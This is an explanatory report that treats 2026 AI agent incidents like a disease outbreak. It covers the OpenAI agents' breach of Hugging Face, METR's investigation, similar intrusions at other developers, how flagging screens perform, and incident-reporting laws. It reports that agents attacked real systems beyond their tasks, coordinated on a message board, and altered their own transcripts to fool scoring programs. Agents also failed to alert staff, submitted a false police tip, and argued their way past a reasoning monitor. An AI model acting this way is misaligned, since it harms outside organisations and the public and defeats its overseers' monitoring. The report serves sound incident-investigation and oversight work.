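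For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI searched for every transcript that showed an agent using the main board during the breach, which brought the total to about 1,300. The researchers repeated their check and could now match 99 of 100 messages to an agent, although they could not find the exact action for six of them. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%", because a result this good would occur about 4% of the time if the true share were 95%.

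The researchers had limited access to evidence. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and OpenAI blocked access to this model after the breach. The researchers could not prompt it or rerun tasks on it, and OpenAI said its own staff could not either. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request records. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

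METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its access. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and it removed some figures about the size of the experiment. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

### What the transcripts showed

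OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) describes the agents as a sprawling hierarchy in which one agent assigned work to many others. METR also found such assignments, but it found confusion and conflict as well, and could not tell how much the coordination had helped.

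Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. This rarely stopped them, though at least one refused to take part. None alerted OpenAI's staff. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and some of these reasoned that it was not their job or that they had no way to do it.

The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that most agents were mainly looking for information about the program that would score their work, in order to trick it. It roughly estimates that, of the agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly looking for this information and about 30% for solutions or other agents' records. The difference matters for prevention because keeping the answers off the internet would remove only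 the motive to search for solutions.

The figure of 700 depends on a broad case definition. METR counted both agents that attacked Hugging Face and agents whose activity clearly served the attack, such as those that searched the internet for Hugging Face credentials. A definition limited to agents that had entered Hugging Face's systems would give a lower number.

About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack (700 of 1,200), but nobody has published the rate among agents that never found the board. METR could not calculate that rate because OpenAI had selected the final set of transcripts by looking for use of the board. An outbreak investigator would have the same problem when studying an illness in a building with records from only one wing. OpenAI's earlier selection was even less suitable for a comparison because OpenAI had searched for signs of the break-in itself.

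The order of events offers some evidence that the messages mattered. On 11 July, soon after one agent reported a way into Hugging Face, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. In a check against known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but it could reach several hours where few times were known. The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show a rise over a morning, but not always to show which of two agents acted first.

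### Altered transcripts

Agents under investigation may be able to change their own transcripts. METR found entries that did not match what the agent did in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%.

All the false entries METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers and wanted to mislead it. METR found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, but a false entry can mislead a human reader just as well.

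OpenAI's report appears to contradict this finding. It states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors read. Both statements could be true if METR was reading a different kind of record, but neither report explains the difference.

The known alterations could not change the case count much. If all 96 transcripts belonged to agents that had joined the attack without being counted, the total would rise from about 700 to about 796, or from 58% to 66% of the agents on the board. The larger uncertainty comes from alterations that nobody has noticed. METR considers extensive hidden tampering unlikely, because it would expect to have also seen some moderately skilled attempts, but it could not rule it out.

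The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored the messages. METR saw agents try before 14 July to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and it had no transcripts from the days that followed. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because the agents' software environment had reset and erased it.

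### AI readers that made mistakes

There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Basu reports that one of the researchers jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

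The AI readers missed a large amount of data for an early graph and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR used them to search for altered transcripts, they missed several, including the one from the agent that started the message board, so the figure of 96 is a minimum.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second AI reader suggested the behaviour was less worrying because other agents had approved it. METR found no sign that the readers were lying, but was not confident it would have noticed if they were.

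An epidemiologist would want to know the AI readers' sensitivity and specificity, which METR does not report. Even an accurate reader can produce mostly false cases when it searches for something rare. When the AI readers looked for agents that had considered alerting a human, they flagged ten, of which three to six were genuine. A reader that wrongly flags one transcript in 200 would flag six or seven of the 1,300 by mistake. A person therefore has to check every flagged case when the behaviour is rare.

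The finding that no agent alerted staff could be wrong in the opposite way, because a reader might have missed an alert. This seems unlikely, since staff would presumably have received it.

Counts also depended on the instructions. Using a narrow definition, the readers found that at least 20% of agents had shown interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also included some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

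Missed cases always make a count too low, but their effect on a causal claim depends on which of the compared groups they occur in. In an invented example, investigators compare 100 agents that used the message board with 100 that did not, and count how many in each group attacked an outside system.

| | Board users | Other agents | Total cases | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number of cases | 60 | 10 | 70 | 6 |
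| Investigators miss a fifth in both groups | 48 | 8 | 56 | 6 |
| Investigators miss a fifth among board users only | 48 | 10 | 58 | 4.8 |

In the second row, the count is wrong but the comparison still holds. In the third row, the message board looks less dangerous than it was. The Hugging Face evidence could easily produce the errors in the third row. Agents used the board to share methods of altering transcripts, so false entries should be more common among agents that used it. An AI reader that excuses behaviour because other agents approved it would also make most of its errors in that group.

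Claims about motives are weaker still, because they depend on an AI's summary of written reasoning, and that reasoning may itself be misleading. METR says it did not have time to check its classification of motives in detail.

### The investigations compared with the outbreak steps

The table takes the two investigations together and compares them with CDC's 13 steps.

| Step | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
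| 1. Prepare for field work | Partly done | METR and OpenAI agreed on questions and dates before starting, but the researchers discovered which records they needed only as they worked. |
| 2. Establish that there is an outbreak | Partly done | One break-in was reason enough to investigate. OpenAI later measured similar behaviour in training, but gave no expected level. |
| 3. Verify the diagnosis | Done | Stolen credentials and a server address linked OpenAI's records to Hugging Face's. |
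| 4. Construct a case definition | Partly done | METR's AI readers applied set criteria, but did not grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed. |
| 5. Find cases systematically | Partly done | The search was nearly complete for the main board from 7 to 13 July. METR could not search other periods, and other companies found their own incidents later. |
| 6. Describe the cases | Done | METR described the agents' activity by hour, model and type of work. |
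| 7. Develop hypotheses | Done | The reports suggest unsolvable tasks, long running times, messages from other agents and rewards in training. |
| 8. Test the hypotheses | Partly done | OpenAI compared tasks and budgets and ran preliminary experiments. METR had no comparison group. |
| 9. Refine and test again | Not done | Neither report separates the effects of the suspected causes. |
| 10. Compare with other evidence | Partly done | Hugging Face's records support the account of the break-in, but the two reports disagree about altered records and motives. |
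| 11. Control the source | Done | OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and shut down the main model by 25 July. |
| 12. Maintain surveillance | Partly done | OpenAI was still extending its monitoring when it published its report. |
| 13. Communicate the findings | Done | Both reports are public, with redactions in METR's. |

OpenAI's control measures came too late to stop the attack. A large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects something outside the agents ended their runs, but does not know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI learned that the agents were its own.

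### How independent the outside investigation was

Critics argued that OpenAI's terms left METR too little freedom for its work to count as independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed to only certain questions, supplied all the records and kept the right to remove information. It could also decline to invite METR to investigate the next incident. Some critics wanted AI companies to accept investigations closer to those of US air crashes, in which a government agency decides what to examine and publish.

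METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted the computing credits. It acknowledged in a footnote to its report that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. The researchers stood by their conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way.

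OpenAI did not employ METR's investigators but had some control over their work, so they were only partly independent. The three visits show how much that control mattered. If the work had ended on 31 July as planned, METR would have had data on less than a third of the relevant activity and would not have known that agents had altered transcripts, which it discovered in August. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back, but it could have refused. Like WHO's experts, METR could investigate only with consent. It has since proposed terms of access for future investigations.

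Public officials can demand evidence without the company's agreement. Sabin reports that in August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. This power to demand evidence is separate from any legal duty OpenAI may have had to report the breach.

The researchers called their answers preliminary. They were satisfied that nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the two models, that the agents had collaborated on a large scale, and that many had recognised the attack as outside their task. They were less sure about deception, because their searches could have missed a few serious attempts to mislead people. Overall, they were less confident than they would be about a simpler incident, where people can read the records themselves. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not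 part of their task, so the account of the warning signs in May and June still comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

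## The search for further cases at AI companies, and what they disclosed

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Over the following months, developers, testers and affected organisations reported other cases, some already months old. Health departments also find further cases, including old ones, when they ask every hospital to recheck its files after one unusual infection.

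### What turned up, and who found it

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude, the company's family of models, could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left internet access open, and the model got into a real organisation's systems.

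In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked that company in four runs. In another, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, only because it had to collect transcripts for an outside inquiry that METR was preparing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July review had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

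The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, detected its own case while it was happening. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had been testing seven models in 122 runs and had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

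Other developers had cases too:

- **OpenAI.** A model mistook a real website for its fictional target, which had the same name, and used login details it found there, according to the website Noqta. Irregular had built this test as well, and reported the incident on 29 July. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour, as the Associated Press recalled in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).
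- **Meta.** The company confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, the subject of CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).
- **Google.** The company confirmed similar break-ins. The Indian Express put the number of companies at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

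Five of these intrusions, Anthropic's four and the OpenAI website case, happened in tests that Irregular built. A line list with a column for each test's builder would make this obvious, as a column for the caterer would in a food outbreak. The shared builder does not show that Irregular's tests were unusually risky, because nobody has published how many comparable runs took place in other builders' tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the changes the firm has made and announces a white paper on running such tests securely.

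In October Anthropic reported four categories of milder events in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026): running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-reading tool.

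The forms included the 20 incomplete visa applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and 19 to August, so most came after Anthropic began its July review. That review covered only cybersecurity tests, so it did not include a model practising on government forms. On 18 July, another model working through randomly chosen web pages came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October.

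The people running the agents found most of the cases in their own records, though Epoch AI itself reported the agents that had probed its website during the Trajectory Labs test. Some outside defences worked without anyone recognising an AI agent. The software registry automatically removed the malicious package, and the police website marked the tip as spam. In Philadelphia in 1976, doctors could see that their patients were ill even though they could not name the disease, but the owner of a website may see nothing, or only one more piece of spam.

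### A case definition for unauthorised action

These events reached the public under different names, including incidents, unsanctioned actions and unintended model actions. An outbreak investigator would want one written rule for all of them. For "an agent acted on a real outside system without authorisation", it might have four parts:

- **Operator.** An AI developer, a testing firm or a government tester was running the agent, either in a test or for its own internal work.
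- **Time.** The action took place between February 2025, when Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests, and November 2026.
- **Action.** The agent entered a computer system belonging to someone else, changed it or submitted something to it.
- **Authorisation.** The owner of that system had not allowed such an action.

The evidence then sets the level of certainty:

- **Suspected:** screening software has flagged a run, or someone has reported an action, but nobody has checked the transcript.
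- **Probable:** the operator has found the action in its records or has publicly confirmed it.
- **Confirmed:** evidence from outside the operator matches, such as an entry in the owner's own records.

Whether an action is authorised depends here on the owner of the system the agent acts on, because the agent's instructions often don't cover the action. Anthropic had told the model that sent the police tip not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions alone therefore did not forbid the tip. The police, however, invite tips from people who know something about a case, and the model had made its information up.

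The case definition also leaves out what the agent believed, because requiring the agent to know that its target was real could exclude incidents in which the agent reasoned badly about whether it was. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they took them for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. AISI's researchers saw the same pattern when they recreated their own test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing around it is real.

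Accidental internet access is a suspected cause, so it does not belong in the definition either. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, so a definition that required the access to be accidental would have excluded its cases.

The definition also does not assign blame. One expert in Scientific American objected to talk of AI "going rogue", saying that these agents had done the hacking they were asked to do and that such language hides the decisions of the people who set up the tests. That may be right, but it concerns why the cases happened, and an investigator can count them before explaining them.

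| Event | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Confirmed | Both companies' records match |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Confirmed | The software registry detected and removed it |
| Anthropic's other three intrusions | Probable | Anthropic found them in its transcripts |
| OpenAI model on a real website | Probable | OpenAI disclosed it after Irregular's report |
| Meta and Google intrusions | Probable | The companies confirmed them |
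| Actions during AISI's test | Confirmed, at least in part | GitHub, the site where much of it happened, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms |
| False police tip | Confirmed | Police found it in the website's records |
| 20 visa applications | Probable | Anthropic's reviewers found them |
| Commands on a server; restricted data | Probable | Anthropic found them in its own review |
| Link-shortening services | Not a case | Anyone may use these services, and the limit the model got around was Anthropic's own |
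| Probing of Epoch AI's website | Not a case unless attempts count | The agents tried to exploit the site |
| Runs or episodes still under review | Suspected at most | Nobody has finished checking them |

"Probable" means only that the evidence comes from one side. It is not a judgement on Anthropic's honesty. Its staff have read the transcripts closely, and there is little reason to doubt that the intrusions happened.

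Some rows would be classified differently under other definitions. Hoefer describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. The definition does not require that anyone outside be affected, so the link-shortening might qualify if it was significant enough, although it is not a case under the definition above. The guidance also has a category for near misses, which could cover an agent's failed attempt to break in somewhere.

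### How the count changes

The table below counts each incident once, except that it separately counts each of the three companies Google's model entered. The totals are minimums because Anthropic's October report gives categories of behaviour, and the table assumes only one event each for the server flaw and the restricted data.

| What counts | Events included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins only | Hugging Face (1), Anthropic's intrusions (4), the server flaw (1), the OpenAI website (1), Meta (1), Google (3) | 11 |
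| Any unauthorised action, even if harmless | The above, plus AISI's test (1), the police tip (1), the visa applications (1) and the restricted data (1) | 15 |
| Attempts as well | The above, plus Epoch AI's website (1) | 16 |

Including attempts could add one event or thousands, depending on what counts as an attempt. In one of Anthropic's intrusions, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found one it could enter. If every scan is an attempt on a separate system, the total rises from 16 to more than 9,000. The words "attempts count" allow that total, but few investigators would want it, because most websites receive automated scans all the time.

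The unit of counting matters just as much. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* records AISI's whole test as one incident. That test counts as 10 cases if each run is a case, and 19 if each action is. The test and the visa applications together can therefore add 2 or 39 to the total, depending on the unit.

Several published numbers cannot go into the table. METR had earlier compiled a list of 44 incidents, and some of OpenAI's six reports may describe events already in the table, so adding the lists together without comparing their entries could count some events twice. "Unexpected or concerning" behaviour is also a broader category than action on an outside system. The tens of thousands of episodes reported in September to be under review are even less comparable to a count of cases, as a screening calculation shows.

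### Why most flagged runs are false alarms

Companies use software to flag transcripts for people to check. As with METR's AI readers, many of the flagged transcripts are false alarms when real cases are rare.

Suppose a company has 100,000 runs, of which 200 contain an unauthorised action. Its screen has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 190 of the 200. Its specificity is 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,800 runs, or 998.

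| | Real case | No case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 998 | 1,188 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,802 | 98,812 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 190 of the 1,188 flagged runs (16%) are real cases. The screen has cut the number of runs by almost 99%, but human review becomes the bottleneck because people still have to read more than a thousand transcripts to find the real cases. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. If a reviewer needed two hours to judge each run, reviewing all 1,188 would take 2,376 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and about five-sixths of that time would be spent on false alarms.

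A stricter screen with a specificity of 99.9% would reduce the false alarms from 998 to about 100. But if it also lowered the sensitivity to 80%, the company would miss 40 real cases instead of 10. A company that wants to warn every affected organisation should therefore accept more false alarms than one that only wants to know which kinds of behaviour are common.

Real cases can be much rarer than in this example. Anthropic's July review found six runs with intrusions among 141,006. The invented screen would wrongly flag about 1,410 of those runs, so fewer than one in 200 flagged runs would contain an intrusion. If 20,000 episodes were under review, they would include 3,200 real cases at a rate of 16%, but only 100 at a rate of one in 200.

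To handle the volume, Anthropic screened the 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those. A second stage like this needs to be extremely specific, because wrongly flagging even one transcript in a thousand would still leave people with 9,200 to read.

The double scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. A scan that detects 70% of incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan.

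A search may also be more likely to miss the worst cases. Anthropic tested new software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It caught the other incidents it was tested on but missed the one with the malicious package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A company that relied on this monitor would undercount the agents that argue most convincingly that they are doing no harm.

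No sensitivity figure covers transcripts that were never screened. In July, Anthropic missed the January incident because it had not searched those runs. A health department can miss cases in the same way if nobody telephones one of the hospitals. The false police tip may be another example. Anthropic found it in late September, after reporting that its widest search had turned up nothing else as severe as the four intrusions. The search may have excluded or misclassified that run, or reviewers may have seen it and judged it too minor for the September report.

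### How soon the public heard

| Event | When it happened | When the operator found it | When the owner heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for those Anthropic could reach | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Actions during AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August, for GitHub | 4 August |
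| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | By early October | Early October | 9 October |

Anthropic and AISI usually published within days or weeks of finding a case, and most of the delay came before they found it. Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after it arrived, and for most of that time nobody at Anthropic knew about it either. Police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reported criticism of the company for taking two months.

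OpenAI has set itself voluntary disclosure targets of six and twelve business days. If the days are counted from when an incident is discovered, Anthropic's July post, published after four business days, and AISI's report, published after five, would have met the shorter target. The police tip might have met the longer one, yet it was the case that drew complaints about delay. A deadline counted from discovery encourages companies to publish quickly but does nothing about those that are slow to look for incidents. The 24-hour rule for reporting outbreaks to WHO has the same weakness. A second target, for how often a company searches its transcripts, would address that.

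### What they publish, and who chooses

Anthropic has published the most varied material. It issued a first account in July, a long analysis in September, and the report on milder behaviour in October, followed later that month by *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It also released the transcript of the run with the malicious package, so outsiders can check at least one of its interpretations. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations involved, and in October it left out names and some details, partly at those organisations' request.

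Ezell and colleagues offer a way to judge such reports by dividing the possible causes of an agent incident into the system's training and design, the circumstances and inputs of the particular run, and the agent's own errors of observation, understanding, decision or action. Anthropic's September analysis addresses all three. Anthropic searched the training data without finding a single root cause, described the faulty test setup, and reran parts of the transcripts to see how the models had reasoned. The October report gives much less detail on each event, which is reasonable for a false tip that ended up marked as spam but leaves outsiders with less to learn from.

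OpenAI first announced the Hugging Face breach, then published a technical report five weeks later and the six further reports in September. Meta and Google confirmed their cases, so outsiders at least know that these happened.

AISI, which is not a company, gave the most useful numbers because it published how many runs each model had, so readers can calculate rates that a list of incidents alone would not provide. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, which limits what their rate can show, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others, and later agents found and used them.

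In all these cases, the organisation that ran the agents decided which records to search, which events were severe enough to report, and when to publish. Anthropic has said it will set clear criteria for what it reports and when. Written criteria would let outsiders notice a missing report, provided they had another way to learn of the event.

### Voluntary disclosure and selective reporting

Speed is the best argument for leaving disclosure to the companies. Anthropic published three incidents within a week of opening its review, and it notified the affected organisations before it knew why the models had behaved as they did. One company's announcement can also prompt another to search for cases. Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure had prompted its review, and it urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

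Publishing that quickly made the account less accurate. Anthropic's July post described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. The company also took some comfort in the fact that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. In September it withdrew the claim about operational failures. When it reran the newest model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. Both early interpretations had favoured the company. The dates, targets and actions in the July post proved much more reliable than its explanations, which suggests that companies should publish the facts within days and explain the causes later.

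The September correction is also the best evidence of candour. Anthropic called the incidents serious, admitted that its pre-release testing had given no warning of them, and published results that made its own models look worse. A company is unlikely to volunteer all of that if it expects every sentence to be used in court. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. But a voluntary post on a public website can also be used in court, so the worry about lawsuits is a stronger argument for confidential reporting, such as countries can make to WHO, than for voluntary reporting.

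Companies also have reasons to publish that have little to do with safety. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta joked that Anthropic was boasting of having broken into more companies than OpenAI. Breaking into real systems shows that a model is capable, and a company may not mind customers knowing that, so it has a motive to publicise dramatic intrusions and ignore dull failures. Anthropic's October report counts against this suspicion in Anthropic's case, because it included dull incidents involving forms and link shorteners.

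Selective reporting does the most damage when people compare companies. Suppose two developers each have 50 real cases. One searches thoroughly and publishes the 40 it finds, while the other searches only its cybersecurity tests and publishes three. The more careful company then appears about 13 times as dangerous, even though neither has lied and the second may believe it has only three cases. To make the numbers comparable, each company would have to publish what it searched, how many runs that included, how well the search performed on known cases and how it defined a case. Anthropic and AISI have published some of this information.

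As with disease, selective reporting is harder when several parties can report the same event. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's model, but AISI discovered what it did in the British test and published first, so Anthropic could not have kept the matter quiet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic's separate analysis of the same event were both published on 23 October. AISI had a stake in how the event was reported, since it had opened the internet access and had not watched the runs as they happened, and it admitted both. Epoch AI had no part in the test that reached its website and could report what had happened to it. Few website owners could do the same, because they would first have to recognise that the visitor was an AI agent and then find out who was running it.

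## AI incident reporting laws applied to the incidents of 2026

Companies mostly chose when to disclose the incidents of 2026, but some reporting laws already applied. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain AI incidents to a public authority, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do the same from the beginning of 2027. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

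| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | No duty to publish | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
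| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A summary report from 2027 | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to publish | January 2027 |

Each law depends on a definition that works much like a case definition. A developer compares an event with written criteria and reports the event only if it meets them.

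### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

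The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Near misses do not count, because one of the outcomes must have occurred.

The definition also requires that the AI system led to the harm. An outbreak investigator would leave the cause out of the definition, but a law about AI can hardly do so. A company therefore has to judge whether the AI system caused the harm before it knows whether it must report.

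Article 73 eases this problem for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, the deadline starts once the provider establishes a causal link or sees a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later, much as an outbreak investigator reports a probable case and then tries to confirm it. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. An alteration of this kind happened in Philadelphia in 1976, when hotel staff cleaned the air-conditioning filter before anyone thought to examine it.

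Article 73 sets a deadline of two days for reporting a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the reports go to the national authorities that monitor products on the market. Article 73 has little to apply to yet, because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objected that the draft guidance assumes a single agent and a single cause. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, and nobody has separated the effects of its suspected causes.

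The postponement does not affect Article 55, the rule that matters for frontier models. It covers developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones. These developers must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for these models.

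A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the Act. Developers who sign it promise a first report within two days for a disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act never mentions near misses, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found them in three places in the Code. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can also require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. They do not have to report near misses to the AI Office.

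The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Its powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to a model for testing, requiring corrective measures and, in serious cases, asking a developer to withdraw a model (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

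### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues reproduce its definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- **Stolen or altered models.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
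- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come true. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

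Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. It applies only if the developer judges that the deception has made a catastrophe more likely, and two honest engineers could easily disagree about that. An outbreak case definition such as "three or more loose bowel movements a day" leaves much less room for disagreement.

The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires a short report giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The report has no category for suspected incidents, so a developer that is unsure whether an event qualifies has to decide before filling in the form.

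Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. This lets a website owner or a company's own employee report something the developer has not. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state could learn of weak isolation from a good summary before an accident, but the summary need not list particular events.

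According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain incident reports through a public records request. The state shares them with the governor and the legislature, sometimes after removing what companies call trade secrets, and will publish its first summary report in 2027. A large developer that breaks the law faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and the state's attorney general enforces them.

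### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally wrote a different definition for the RAISE Act, based on harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The amended act uses California's definition but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). An Illinois law with the same deadline and essentially the same definition also takes effect at the start of 2027.

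California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable incident, so a developer can send much the same report to each. Lists of reportable diseases, by contrast, differ between American states, which leaves gaps in national counts. The drawback of a shared definition is that all three states will miss any event it leaves out.

### Four events under three laws

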